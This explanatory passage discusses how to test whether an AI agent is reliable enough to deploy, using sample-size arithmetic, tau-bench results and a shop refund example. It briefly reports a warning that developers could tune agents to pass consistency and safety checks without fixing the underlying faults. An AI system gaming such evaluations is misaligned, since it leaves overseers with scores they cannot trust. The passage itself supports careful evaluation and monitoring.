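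Showing that a model is reliable in a particular use requires correctly labelled examples from that use. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 randomly chosen examples without an error. Even an agent that completed all 26 of the τ-bench tasks could fail on up to 11% of similar ones.

A high score isn't enough to show that a model is suitable for a job, even if it accurately estimates the failure rate. As Rabanser and colleagues note, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone. It also matters which tasks the agent fails. Two agents might each handle 900 of a shop's 1,000 daily refund requests correctly. If one fails only on payments in foreign currencies, the shop can send those 100 requests to its staff and let the agent handle the rest. If the other fails on a different,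 unpredictable 100 each day, staff would have to check all 1,000 to find them.

Rabanser's group suggest that companies require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to normal operation. They warn that developers could learn to score well on these measures without fixing the underlying faults, and that even an agent that meets the minimums needs monitoring in use. In the shop's case, a useful trial would include customers on both sides of the 30-day limit, each asking in several ways, and would count wrongly approved refunds separately from wrongly refused ones.
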